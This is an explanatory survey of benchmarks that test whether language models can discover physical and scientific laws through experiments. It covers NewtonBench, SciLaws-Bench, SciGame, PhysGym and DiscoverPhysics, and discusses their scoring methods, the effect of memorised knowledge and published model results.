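Both parts of LLM-SRBench also supply a fixed table of data. If the table covers only distances near r = 1, where the inverse-square and 1.5-power laws nearly agree, the solver can't get a reading at r = 4 to tell them apart.

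### How NewtonBench hides a law

NewtonBench starts from 12 well-known laws in different areas of physics, including gravitation, refraction and radioactive decay. Zheng and colleagues altered each law by changing its operations, such as replacing addition with multiplication, or its numbers, such as exponents. Easy versions have one or two changes. Medium versions add one or two more to an easy version, and hard versions add one or two more to a medium version. This produced nine versions of each law, or 108 in total.

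The altered laws stay dimensionally consistent, meaning both sides of the equation have the same units. In Newton's law of gravitation, the constant G has units of m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻². If the force falls off as 1/r^1.5 instead of 1/r², G must have units of m^2.5 kg⁻¹ s⁻² to keep the equation consistent. Every law in the benchmark contains at least one constant whose units can be adjusted this way.

Each of the 108 laws appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the plainest setting, the simulator returns the quantity the law describes. In the other two, the simple and complex systems, the law is one of several linked equations, and the agent knows all the others. For example, the simulator might report how far a body moves from rest in a short time, instead of the force on it. The agent can calculate the force from that distance because it knows how force produces acceleration and how acceleration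 produces movement.

The agent chooses its own experiments by setting the inputs, such as two masses and the distance between them, and the simulator returns the output. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that the agent already knows which variables matter. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), by contrast, the worlds can contain particles that the agent can't see.

### Two scores for one answer

Symbolic accuracy is the share of tasks in which the submitted law has the same form as the hidden one, whatever the values of its physical constants. A model judge decides, and it agreed with human experts 98.3% of the time. The prediction error, called the root mean squared logarithmic error (RMSLE), compares the law's predictions ŷ with the true values y at N test points:

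RMSLE = √[ (1/N) Σ (log(ŷᵢ + 1) − log(yᵢ + 1))² ]

Taking logarithms stops the largest values from dominating the score, but adding 1 first makes the score insensitive to errors in small values. A law that predicts half the true value is off by 0.69 on this scale when the true value is 1,250, but by only 0.06 when it is 0.125.

*Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026) found two more weaknesses in the code that calculates this error. The code ignores whether a prediction is positive or negative, and it skips any test point where the submitted law returns no number. One submitted law for refraction returned a number at only 770 of the 4,259 points where the true law has a value. Its error was 0.957, slightly lower than the average of 1.046 for the same model and set-up.

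### Results from 2025

Zheng and colleagues tested eleven models, four times each. Without a code interpreter, GPT-5 recovered 75.9% of the laws, GPT-5-mini 53.1%, DeepSeek-R1 43.4% and GPT-4.1 only 5.8%. GPT-5's accuracy depended on both the law and its surroundings:

| GPT-5, symbolic accuracy | Easy laws | Medium laws | Hard laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law alone | 90.3% | 90.3% | 87.5% |
| Simple system | 92.4% | 81.9% | 64.6% |
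| Complex system | 72.9% | 63.2% | 40.3% |

The same hard laws appear in all three rows, so the surrounding equations caused the fall from 87.5% to 40.3%. GPT-5 could usually find a hard law when it could measure the relevant quantity directly. It often failed when it first had to calculate that quantity from other outputs, even though it had the equations to do so. Low scores in complex systems are therefore partly due to long calculations.

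Like Zhang's test of parallel worlds, NewtonBench has no unaltered laws for comparison, whereas *SciGame* (2026) uses both real and counterfactual worlds.

A code interpreter helped the weaker models but made the stronger ones worse. Zheng and colleagues found that strong models with an interpreter stopped exploring too early and fitted the constants of a plausible formula when they should have been looking for a different one.

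Even very small amounts of noise in the measurements sharply reduced symbolic accuracy, which may be because noise makes wrong formulas harder to rule out. If an agent knows that a force follows a power law, exact readings of 1 at r = 1 and 0.3536 at r = 2 fix the exponent at 1.5. If each reading has an error of 1%, the estimated exponent is off by about 0.02, and the agent can still guess 1.5. However, an extra term that changes the force by half a percent is obvious in exact data but hard to detect in a few readings with 1% noise. With noisy data, a mismatch in the fourth decimal place that would otherwise prove a formula wrong may be due to the noise alone.

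### Newer scores, with and without added search

The NewtonBench papers of October and November 2026 mostly test ways of organising a model's search. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares a plain agent, which alternates between reasoning and experiments, with the same model using a method called EpiCompass. EpiCompass records every hypothesis and whether each experiment supports it, conflicts with it or is neutral. Before proposing a law, the model writes four candidates and picks one. It reviews the whole record before giving its final answer.

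| Symbolic accuracy, no noise | Plain agent | With EpiCompass | Hard laws in complex systems, plain | Hard laws in complex systems, EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 72.1% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 60.9% | 3.7% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7% | 53.0% | 7.4% | 17.6% |

None of these three is among the strongest models of December 2026, and all scored below GPT-5's 2025 result. The table is therefore better evidence about EpiCompass than about model progress.

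The record of evidence seems to matter more than the extra candidates. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote four candidates and picked one without the record, it reached only 49.9%. Yu and colleagues checked 243 of the model's runs for mistakes. In 25.1% of runs, the plain agent made claims its own data didn't support, and in 15.7% it kept a hypothesis after recognising evidence against it. EpiCompass reduced these rates to 19.8% and 9.5%.

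Mandve and Fernando's method puts a program in charge of most of the measurements. The model proposes laws, the program picks the next inputs, and the model then writes the final law in a fresh session from the collected data. They tested it on medium laws in the plainest setting, without noise, using two old models. With a code interpreter, the results were:

| | GPT-4.1-mini, free agent | GPT-4.1-mini, with program | GPT-4.1, free agent | GPT-4.1, with program |
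|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements per run | 22.5 | 8.6 | 43.0 | 8.9 |
| Mean RMSLE | 2.514 | 0.202 | 0.626 | 0.149 |
| Symbolic accuracy | 16.7% | 40.3% | 37.5% | 43.1% |

GPT-4.1 improved much more at predicting the hidden law's output than at finding the law. Its prediction error fell by three-quarters, but its symbolic accuracy rose by less than six points.

The program's choice of measurements probably didn't cause the difference. GPT-4.1 recovered 11 of 24 laws when the program picked inputs at random and 10 of 24 when it picked inputs where the proposed laws disagreed. The program also fitted power laws to the data automatically and showed the model the results, while the free agent had to do its own fitting. After the opening measurements, the program could take only four at a time, which partly explains why it took fewer overall.

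In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026) used the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 on a few medium laws with the variables' names hidden. They distinguished strict recovery, where the submitted formula has exactly the hidden form, from containment, where it includes the hidden form as a special case. For example, F = k/r^p contains both the inverse-square law (p = 2) and the inverse 1.5-power law (p = 1.5).

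The agent from *LLM-AutoSciLab* often submitted formulas that contained the true law, but it never passed the strict test. Yuh's own method, which fits every candidate and weighs them with Bayes' rule, often passed. However, the test compares formulas before their constants have values, so k/r^p would fail even if the agent had correctly estimated p as 1.5.

### SciLaws-Bench: real data

NewtonBench's data come from altered textbook laws, usually without noise. Huang and colleagues built SciLaws-Bench (released in September 2026) from problems that scientists are still working on and whose published formulas could be improved. Its 118 problems span six disciplines and draw on 381 papers and about 8 million data points.

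In 66 of the problems, one formula with one set of constants has to cover all the data. In the other 52, the formula has to work for several groups of data, and some constants can differ between groups. One of these problems is to predict how strongly a crystal bends light of different wavelengths. The model works out a formula from data on 11 crystals. The formula is then fitted to part of the data for three new crystals and tested on the rest.

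Every problem comes in two settings. In the Real setting, the model receives fixed data and tries to beat the published formulas. Nobody knows the true law, so the submission gets one score for fit and another for scientific validity. For most measures of error, the fit score is

S = 1 − ½ × (error of the submitted formula / error of the best published formula)

with negative values raised to 0. Suppose the best published formula has an error of 0.08 on data that the model hasn't seen. A submission with half that error, 0.04, scores 1 − ½ × ½ = 0.75. Matching the published formula scores 0.5, and an error of 0.12 scores 0.25. Anything from 0.16 upwards scores 0, so the score can't distinguish a formula with twice the published error from one with a hundred times as much.

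Some problems use R², the share of the variation in the data that a formula explains. The published rule for these problems is written differently but is equivalent, with the unexplained share as the error. If the best published formula explains 90% of the variation, a submission that explains 95% halves the unexplained share and scores 0.75.

To score scientific validity, a model judge runs the formula and checks it against a list of criteria based on the literature. Typical criteria are whether the output stays positive, rises when it should, and depends on the right variables. The score is the share of criteria the formula satisfies. It drops to 0 if the code hides a lookup table or many fitted constants, since such code can reproduce data without expressing any law.

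### SciLaws-Bench: parallel worlds

The Parallel setting does have a hidden law. Huang and colleagues used language models to write a new variant of a published formula for each problem. For example, the variant of a law for how earthquake shaking weakens with distance adds a term for the energy the ground absorbs on the way. They built a simulator that follows the new law, with constants fitted to the real data and noise that resembles the scatter in that data.

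The model starts with no data and can run up to ten batches of experiments. A model judge compares the form of its answer with the hidden law and gives one of five scores:

| Score | What the model recovered |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing relevant |
| 0.25 | The relevant variables or the general trend |
| 0.5 | The published formula |
| 0.75 | The published formula and most of the added terms |
| 1 | The whole hidden law |

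A model that remembers the published formula can therefore score 0.5 without learning anything from its experiments, but it has to find something new to score higher.

### Results for fourteen models

Huang and colleagues gave every model the same tools and set reasoning effort to medium for models that had such a setting. The table gives average scores as percentages.

| Model | Fit (Real) | Validity (Real) | Structure (Parallel) |
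|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 58.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 78.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 46.1 | 74.6 | 50.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.8 | 74.2 | 52.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.9 | 80.2 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 44.0 | 81.3 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 43.8 | 72.7 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.7 | 77.0 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 40.6 | 74.1 | 46.6 |
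| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1 | 80.9 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 37.2 | 72.5 | 42.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6 | 56.0 | 33.5 |

GPT-6 stands out only on structure, where it beat GPT-5.5 by 14.2 points (95% interval 8.9 to 19.7). Its leads of about one point on fit and validity could be due to chance. GPT-6 recovered the whole hidden law in 42% of the problems. Ten of the fourteen models had structure scores between 42 and 53, about what a model would get by submitting the published formula every time. The newer models in OpenAI's GPT-6 family and Anthropic's Claude Fable family aren't in the table.

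Laws that fitted the data better were only slightly more likely to be more valid. Huang and colleagues compared 9,279 pairs of submissions, each pair addressing the same problem, and found that the better-fitting submission was also more valid in 53.6% of pairs, counting ties in validity as half. If fit and validity were unrelated, the figure would be 50%. It rose to 66.4% for pairs whose fit scores differed by at least 0.4.

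Ties pull this figure towards 50%, and a short checklist produces many of them. If half the pairs were tied, the better-fitting formula would have been more valid in about 57% of the rest, which is still a weak relationship. In a problem about how gold captures neutrons, Qwen3.7-Max had the best fit of any model, scoring 0.73. But its formula included a second peak that isn't in the data, satisfied two of the five checklist items and failed the check for hidden constants, so its validity score was 0.

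### Two formulas for the same curve

As with the two force laws, a formula can predict closely over a limited range and still be wrong. One of the Parallel problems is based on the Keeling curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa, Hawaii, since 1958. The hidden law is an exponential, A + Be^(k(t − T₀)), where t is the year. GPT-5.5 fitted both an exponential and a quadratic to its measurements, then submitted the quadratic:

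369.4 + 1.880x + 0.01375x²

Here x is the number of years since 2000, and the result is in parts per million. An exponential can follow this quadratic very closely. If its constants are chosen to match the quadratic in 1958, 1992 and 2026, it is

262.9 + 51.77e^(0.01702(t − 1958))

| Year | Quadratic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 319 | 282 |
| 1958 | 315 | 315 |
| 1992 | 355 | 355 |
| 2012 | 394 | 393 |
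| 2026 | 428 | 428 |
| 2100 | 695 | 843 |

Between 1958 and 2026 the two formulas never differ by more than about 1.3 parts per million, much less than the yearly swing of about 6 as plants grow and decay. By 2100 they differ by almost 150 parts per million. Extending the quadratic to years before 1958 would also have shown that it implies carbon dioxide was falling until about 1932.

GPT-5.5 couldn't test either prediction, because the simulator accepts only dates between 1958 and 2026. It could have averaged many readings inside that range to detect the small difference, or chosen the exponential on scientific grounds. Its answer scored 0.25 for structure. In the Real version of the same problem, it submitted a cubic trend with three yearly cycles and scored 0.78 for fit, more than a published formula with 12 constants.

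Many formulas can fit the same data. In a problem about the electric charge inside the proton, GPT-5.4-mini tried six forms that fitted the data about equally well. The fitting data stopped at 1.83 on the horizontal axis, while the test data ran from 2.07 to 5.85. At 5.85, the six forms' predictions ranged from 0.09 to 1.02. The form it submitted passed every validity check but had a larger error than the best published formula.

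A well-chosen experiment can show which candidate equation is right, if the solver can run it. Yuh and colleagues give the example of a drug that slows an enzyme. The drug may compete with the molecule that the enzyme acts on, or it may attach somewhere else. Let S be the concentration of that molecule. With suitable units and drug dose, the standard formulas give a reaction rate of S/(S + 2) if the drug competes and S/(2S + 2) if it attaches elsewhere. At S = 0.1 the rates are 0.048 and 0.045, which a noisy instrument may not distinguish. At S = 100 they are 0.98 and 0.50, because a high concentration of the molecule displaces a competing drug but has no effect on one attached elsewhere.

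### Finding a good law and submitting it

Like GPT-5.5, other models sometimes considered one kind of formula and submitted another. Huang and colleagues scored the formulas that each model tried during its runs on the 66 single-group problems in the Real setting. On average, the best formula GPT-5.4-mini tried scored 0.14 higher on fit than the one it submitted. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was only 0.03 to 0.04.

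Some gap between the best formula a model tried and the one it chose is unavoidable, because the researchers picked the best formula using test data that the model never saw. The best of many candidates on any test also scores well partly by luck. But several of the weaker models had tried formulas about as good as the leading models' best, so their lower scores came largely from choosing badly among the formulas they had tried.

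Giving a model more attempts doesn't solve this unless it can pick out the good ones. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini solve every Real problem 20 times and then choose among its answers. Going from 5 attempts to 20 raised the best fit among the answers by 4.5 points, but raised the fit of the chosen answer by less than 2. When choosing among five answers, the model passed over one that was better on fit or validity and at least as good on the other 60% of the time.

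Stronger models may be much better at this. Yuh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a list of 12 formulas, one of them correct, and 20 measurements from NewtonBench tasks. It picked the correct formula in 90.0% of 70 runs. A Bayesian calculation on the same data picked it in 78.6%, but its predictions were almost as accurate as those from Claude's chosen formulas with constants fitted the same way. Unlike Claude in this test, scientists can't assume that the correct formula is among their candidates.

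### What the memory audit explains

Huang and colleagues' memory audit also helps explain the scores. The 11 formulas that all fourteen models recalled include the Beer–Lambert law for how materials absorb light and the Gutenberg–Richter law for how often earthquakes of each size occur.

In the Real setting, models beat the best published formula in 12% of attempts at the 11 problems that every model remembered and in 36% of attempts at the 46 that none remembered. They roughly matched it in 49% and 16% of attempts, respectively. One explanation is that models submit a formula they remember and stop looking. For example, GPT-5.5 recalled the standard formula for how gravity varies with latitude and tied with it exactly. But a formula may also be famous because it is hard to improve on, and the audit can't separate these explanations.

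The Parallel results are clearer because the hidden laws are new. Models recovered at least the published formula in 92% of attempts at problems that every model remembered, and in 61% of attempts at problems that none remembered. But they recovered the whole hidden law in only 12% to 13% of attempts, regardless of how well known the published formula was. All fourteen models found the published form of the Beer–Lambert law, but none found the terms that Huang and colleagues had added.

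Memory therefore helps a model reach a score of 0.5, and the rest must come from the measurements. GPT-6 recovered the whole law in 39% of the problems whose published formula no model remembered, close to its 42% overall. This is some of the best evidence from these benchmarks that a language model can infer a law it hasn't read.

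## Separating prior knowledge from experimental evidence

A model may find the right law because it remembered it, inferred it from the data or chose informative experiments. NewtonBench, which uses altered laws, and the memory audit by Huang and colleagues each examine some of these possibilities. *SciGame*, from October 2026, compares all three on the same problems.

Models attempt each problem with no observations, with a fixed set of observations, and with experiments they choose themselves. They do this for both the real law and an altered version. Any success without observations must come from prior knowledge or the task description. The improvement with fixed observations comes from the evidence, and any further improvement with chosen experiments should come from choosing them well. The gap between the real and altered laws should measure how much familiarity matters, but only if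 the two are otherwise equally hard to discover.

### Twelve versions of one problem

The benchmark has 20 historical laws, such as Ohm's and Coulomb's, and 24 relations from 23 papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model tested, has a training cutoff of 30 April, so the papers should not be in any model's training data.

One of the recent relations concerns davemaoite, a mineral in the Earth's lower mantle. It gives the temperature in kelvin at which the mineral's crystal structure changes, for pressures P from 36 to 124 gigapascals (GPa):

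T = 533 + 2.4P

The altered law replaces P with 36 + (P − 36)²/88. The two laws agree at both ends of the pressure range and differ most in the middle. At 80 GPa, the real law gives 725 K and the altered law gives 672 K.

In the identification task, the model sees both formulas, g and g′, blended into one:

G = (1 − s)g + sg′

The hidden value s is 0 for the real law and 1 for the altered one. A reading of 672 K at 80 GPa is therefore enough to determine which law applies. In the discovery task, the model receives only a description of the set-up and has to write the formula itself.

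The two laws, two tasks and three ways of supplying observations make twelve versions of each problem. The fixed set has four observations. A model that chooses its own experiments has no preset limit on how many it runs, but it must keep at least two hypotheses, state its confidence in each, and predict the result of every experiment under each one. It can submit an answer only when its confidence in one hypothesis reaches a threshold.

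### The prediction score and the two standards

The prediction score compares a submitted formula ĝ with the true law g at N test points:

S = 1 / (1 + (1/N) Σ eᵢ), where eᵢ = |ĝ(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| / (a + λ|g(xᵢ)|)

Each error eᵢ is a multiple of the permitted tolerance, which has a fixed part a and a part proportional to the true value. Suppose the altered davemaoite law holds, the tolerance is 10 K everywhere (a = 10, λ = 0), and a model submits the real law:

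| Pressure | Submitted law | True (altered) law | Error in tolerances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 GPa | 672.2 K | 632.6 K | 3.96 |
| 80 GPa | 725.0 K | 672.2 K | 5.28 |
| 102 GPa | 777.8 K | 738.2 K | 3.96 |

The average error is 4.4 tolerances, so the score is 1/5.4, or about 0.19.

Under the weak standard, a run succeeds if every error is within the tolerance and the model followed the rules. A formula that is 5 K off everywhere passes with a score of 0.67, while one that is correct at two points but 12 K off at the third fails despite scoring 0.71. The strict standard also requires the formula to match the hidden expression exactly.

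### Results for nine models

The table averages the published discovery scores of nine models. They include GPT-6 Astra but none of the strongest models of December 2026.

| Observations and standard | Historical law | Historical, altered | Recent law | Recent, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, weak | 49% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| None, strict | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Four fixed, weak | 84% | 14% | 52% | 26% |
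| Four fixed, strict | 52% | 0% | 17% | 9% |
| Chosen, weak | 66% | 36% | 47% | 35% |
| Chosen, strict | 40% | 0.2% | 12% | 9% |

For four fixed observations, the text of *SciGame* reports somewhat different strict averages, with 58.6% on historical laws and zero on their altered versions, and 21.3% on recent laws and 8.9% on their altered versions. The 21.3% can't be right if the individual scores are correct, because no model scored above 20.8%. By either set of averages, altering a historical law reduces strict success to zero, while altering a recent one roughly halves it.

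### Does prior knowledge do the harm?

*SciGame* attributes models' lower performance on altered historical laws to familiar priors, which it describes as a burden. But a model can do worse on an altered law just because its memory no longer helps. Without any observations, models met the weak standard on about half the historical laws and none of the altered ones. To show that memory does harm, one would have to find that models do worse on altered laws than on equally complex laws that resemble nothing they know.

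The altered historical laws are also more complicated than the altered recent ones. The benchmark lists three changes to each historical law but only one or two to most of the recent ones. In Coulomb's law, for example, it changes the exponent of distance from −2 to −1, applies a further power of 1.2 and adds a term that links the two charges. Half of the recent laws have a single input, but only one of the 20 historical laws does.

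Four observations are too few for many of these problems. In Coulomb's law, for example, force depends on two charges and a distance. Even a solver that knew the altered law was a simple power law would have to find three exponents and a constant. Four observations would be just enough for that, leaving none to reveal the extra term. A solver that remembers the exponents of the real law has to find only the constant.

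For the strongest models, the shortage of data explains most of the drop in weak success from real to altered historical laws. When GPT-6 Astra could choose its own experiments, its weak success on the altered laws rose from 20.0% to 95.0%, close to the 100% it achieved on the real ones. GPT-5.5's rose from 18.3% to 85.0%. If prior knowledge were the main obstacle, the extra observations should have helped only a little. Across all nine models, weak success with chosen experiments was about the same on altered historical laws (36%) as on altered recent ones (35%), even though the historical ones had more changes and usually more inputs.

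Under the strict standard, however, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on only 1.7% of the same altered historical laws. The rate is low partly because a model can fail the strict standard even when it has found the law. In the identification task, where the formula is in the prompt, GPT-6 Astra met the weak standard on 77.8% of real recent laws with fixed data but the strict standard on only 38.9%. Strong models also tended to fit the data with polynomials.

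The identification task provides the best evidence that prior knowledge hurts performance, because the model doesn't have to invent the altered law. With four fixed observations, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra met the weak standard every time on both real and altered historical laws. Weaker models often kept the familiar law instead of the altered one. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 95.0% on the real laws to 45.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash from 96.7% to 58.3%.

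Altering the law lowered weak identification success by an average of 25 points for historical laws and 12 points for recent ones. The models hadn't read the recent laws, so familiarity can't explain the whole drop. Without observations, DeepSeek-V4 Flash succeeded on 45.8% of the real recent laws and 5.6% of the altered ones. It may favor the simpler formula or treat s = 0 as the default.

Prior knowledge probably misleads the weaker models. The strongest models can abandon a familiar law when the data contradict it, but they rarely write down the exact law that replaces it.

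### What choosing experiments adds

On altered recent laws, choosing experiments raised GPT-6 Astra's strict success rate from 9.7% to 16.7% (7 to 12 of 72 runs). GPT-5.6 Terra's rate fell from 8.3% to 1.4%, and Qwen3.7 Plus's stayed at 6.9%. The differences were larger under the weak standard, where GPT-6 Astra rose from 41.7% to 98.6% and GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 30.6% to 5.6%.

GPT-6 Astra's improvement may come from having more observations rather than better ones. Most successful discoveries of altered recent laws took between 9 and 64 experiments. With eight fixed observations, GPT-6 Astra met the weak standard in 65.3% of runs, but when it chose its own experiments, it solved only 30.6% within the first eight. This comparison is biased against choosing experiments, because a run still in progress after eight counts as unsolved, whereas a model with fixed data has to answer. A better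 test would give a second copy of the model the same number of observations at preset points.

The weaker models' losses may not mean they chose bad experiments either. Qwen3.6 Plus met the weak standard on 20.0% of real historical laws when it had no observations, but on none when it chose experiments. It could have ignored the results and given its original answers, so the procedure probably caused many of the failures. A model that struggles to report hypotheses in the required format, or never becomes confident enough to submit, fails regardless of what it has inferred.

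GPT-5.6 Terra's explanations scored much higher than its formulas. With chosen experiments on altered recent laws, it averaged 0.815 out of 1 for explanation and 0.060 for prediction. The model judge gives credit for describing how each input affects the result, and a model can do this correctly even when its numerical predictions are far off.

### Hiding the context and the names

For PhysGym, Chen and colleagues turned 97 physics problems into simulations. The model sets the inputs, runs up to 100 experiments and has to find the equation. The table gives the share of problems solved at each of four levels of information.

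| What the model sees | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem text, variable descriptions and usual symbols | 66.0% | 62.9% | 22.7% |
| Variable descriptions and usual symbols | 49.5% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| Usual symbols only, such as m for mass | 36.1% | 32.0% | 21.6% |
| Anonymous labels only | 30.9% | 27.8% | 12.4% |

Removing the problem text lowers Gemini's and o4-mini's scores the most. With the text, the model has an ordinary physics question and can derive the answer without experiments, so the first row partly measures performance on forward questions. In its successful runs, o4-mini used an average of 7 experiments with full information and 20 with anonymous labels. Removing the symbols alone lowered Gemini's and o4-mini's scores by only 4 or 5 points, which could be due to chance with 97 problems.

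Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than Gemini 2.5 Flash at the two levels with more information but about the same at the other two. It therefore seems better at using physics knowledge but not at inferring a law from measurements. All four models date from 2025.

Prior knowledge also affects which experiments a model runs. In one problem, light strikes a moving mirror and changes the mirror's speed. Without the problem text, Gemini chose light energies so small for the mirror's mass that the speed seemed not to change, and it kept returning to the hypothesis that the speed never changes. The effect depends on 2E/mc², where E is the light's energy, m is the mirror's mass and c is the speed of light. For a 1 kg mirror, even a ratio of 0.01 requires about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules. A solver who knows that relativity matters has a reason to try such an extreme value. A fixed data set that included one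 would have revealed part of the answer.

Some problems were easier with less information, and Chen and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge can get in the way. Two of their examples are weaker than they look. In the first, a charged ball moves inside a rotating tube, and the correct speed of rotation is

ω = 4√(13kqQ / (23mL³))

Given variable descriptions but no problem text, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 3.0072√(kqQ/(mL³)). The formula had the right form, and its constant matched the exact value, 4√(13/23), to four decimal places. It failed only because the task requires an exact equation.

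In the second example, Gemini 2.5 Pro found a law for electric charge on a disc after 14 observations with anonymous labels, but failed after 33 observations with the usual symbols. Chen and colleagues suggest that the symbols a and r biased models towards formulas that use the ratio a/r. But the correct formula, 2ε₀E₀a/√(a² − r²), also depends on a and r only through their ratio. That bias should therefore have helped the models, so something else must explain the failure.

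### Withheld names in other discovery tests

Other researchers have found larger effects from names. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) asked models to find 26 real scientific equations. Llama-70B and Qwen-14B found all of them when the prompt gave the variables' full names and abbreviations. Every model did substantially worse when the variables were just called A, B and C. Perfect scores from such old models suggest that the names let them recall the equations.

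Variable names improve models' predictions most when data are scarce. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, predict values in 20 scientific data sets. Compared with no names, correct variable names raised the median R² by 0.343 when the models had five examples, but by only 0.04 when they had 100. Attaching the names to the wrong columns removed most of the benefit, so the models were using what the names meant. In separate tests, Ma and colleagues added examples that contradicted the names, and the predictions moved steadily towards the examples, as Bayes' rule requires.

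Models can also find laws without being given names if a program does the fitting, as in the Bayesian method that Yuh and colleagues tested on NewtonBench and three other benchmarks. *LLM-ACES* (Abhyankar, Li and colleagues, 2026) used generic labels for systems of differential equations. Its language model only suggests which operations an equation might contain, and a conventional program searches for the equation. The method recovered up to 70.8% of the equation forms on one benchmark. Neither set of results shows how much names would have helped, because both come from runs without them.

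After ten experiments in *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025), models often predicted better if the prompt hadn't told them what they were studying. The paper tested older models such as GPT-4o in ten simulated settings, including animal growth and the spread of disease. In some cases, a model that knew the subject made a strong assumption, such as that a signal weakened symmetrically around the origin, and didn't revise it. *PhysGym* found that context helped overall, but it requires an exact equation, which a model can draw from physics it already knows. *BoxingGym* scores predictions, so a model without a theory can still do well by following the data.

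The most direct evidence that models can rely on names instead of data comes from biology. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) took 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells and edited the data so that the evidence for each answer was missing or reversed. Agents based on Claude answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. In one run, an agent that had to name the gene identifying a type of blood-vessel cell noticed that the gene was missing from the data, but named it anyway as the only option left.

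When Zhang and Li also hid the gene names on ten of the questions, the share of runs in which agents followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The named and unnamed versions contain the same measurements, so extra complexity can't explain the difference, as it might for the altered laws in *SciGame*. It is less clear whether the agents were wrong to resist the reversed evidence, since a biologist who found a well-known marker gene active in the wrong cells might reasonably suspect a labelling error.

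## Discovering unseen entities and unannounced anomalies

In *SciGame*, PhysGym and Zheng and colleagues' NewtonBench, a model is told which quantities are involved and has to find the formula that connects them. The astronomers who predicted Neptune already had the right equation. Someone first had to notice that Uranus was off course, and then they had to realise that an unobserved planet existed. Several benchmarks test one or both of these steps in simulated worlds.

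### An early simulated laboratory

*DISCOVERYWORLD* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024) is a small two-dimensional world where an agent walks around, picks up objects and uses scientific instruments. Its 120 tasks cover eight themes, each at three levels of difficulty with five variations per level. In one theme, colonists on another planet sometimes fall ill after eating local food, and the agent has to find the cause and prevent further illness. In another, the agent tunes a reactor by working out how a crystal's resonance frequency depends on one of its properties.

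The agent gets separate scores for completing the task, taking relevant steps and explaining what it found. Completing a task doesn't always require an explanation. For example, some human scientists who got stuck tried every possible frequency instead of finding the formula. The 11 scientists completed 66% of their tasks on average and found 55% of the expected knowledge. The best of three agents built on GPT-4o completed 18% of the hardest tasks. GPT-4o is long out of date, but researchers still use the benchmark, as in *EvoBelief* (2026).

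DiscoveryWorld follows realistic, if simplified, science, so prior knowledge helps. The task description also tells the agent that there is a mystery to solve.

### How DiscoverPhysics works

*DiscoverPhysics*, from May 2026, has 22 worlds of moving particles with unfamiliar laws. In one, attraction periodically turns into repulsion. In another, space itself pushes everything in one direction. Others contain particles that the agent can't see. The prompt states that the laws may differ from those of our universe but gives no hint of how.

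The agent has up to 16 rounds. In each round, it can set the starting positions and velocities of test particles, as well as their masses or charges in some worlds, and choose when to measure the particles. The simulator returns their positions and velocities, with some noise in the positions. The agent can also propose a law and have a program fit the law's constants to the data so far.

At the end, the agent submits a written explanation and a Python function that has to predict the paths of particles the agent hasn't seen. The function's error is the mean squared distance between the predicted and true positions, divided by the variance of the true paths, so always predicting the average position would give an error of about 1.

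A model judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the explanation from 0 to 10 against a rubric that the designers wrote for that world. For example, in a world where the force fades exponentially with distance, an explanation must identify the exponential decay and roughly estimate its range to get full marks. One that describes an ordinary power law gets 4 to 6. To pass a world, a submission needs an error below 0.1 and an explanation score of at least 9.

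### Results for eleven models

The table shows six of the eleven models tested. None of the eleven is among the strongest models of December 2026.

| Model | Explanation (0 to 1) | Prediction error | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
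| Kimi K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

In five attempts at each world, Claude Opus 4.7 passed half of the worlds at least once and never solved the other eleven. If it had had the same 26.4% chance of passing each world on every attempt, it would have passed about 78% of them, so its failures were concentrated in those eleven. The strongest models had the most trouble with worlds that have hidden structure, such as unseen matter, several undisclosed kinds of particle or an extra dimension. In the extra-dimension world, the force falls off as 1/r² near the source and as 1/r far from it, so an agent that measures over only one of these ranges will find a simple law that is wrong elsewhere.

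GPT-5.5 predicted outcomes much more accurately than Claude but explained the worlds slightly less well, though the gap in explanation scores could be due to chance. Varying the number of rounds gives better evidence. With two, four or eight rounds, GPT-5.5's explanations scored higher than Claude's. After four rounds, GPT-5.5's explanations and pass rate hardly improved, although its prediction error kept falling. Claude improved on all three measures, and by round 16 its explanations scored higher than GPT-5.5's. *DiscoverPhysics* interprets this as GPT-5.5 settling on a law early and then refining its constants.

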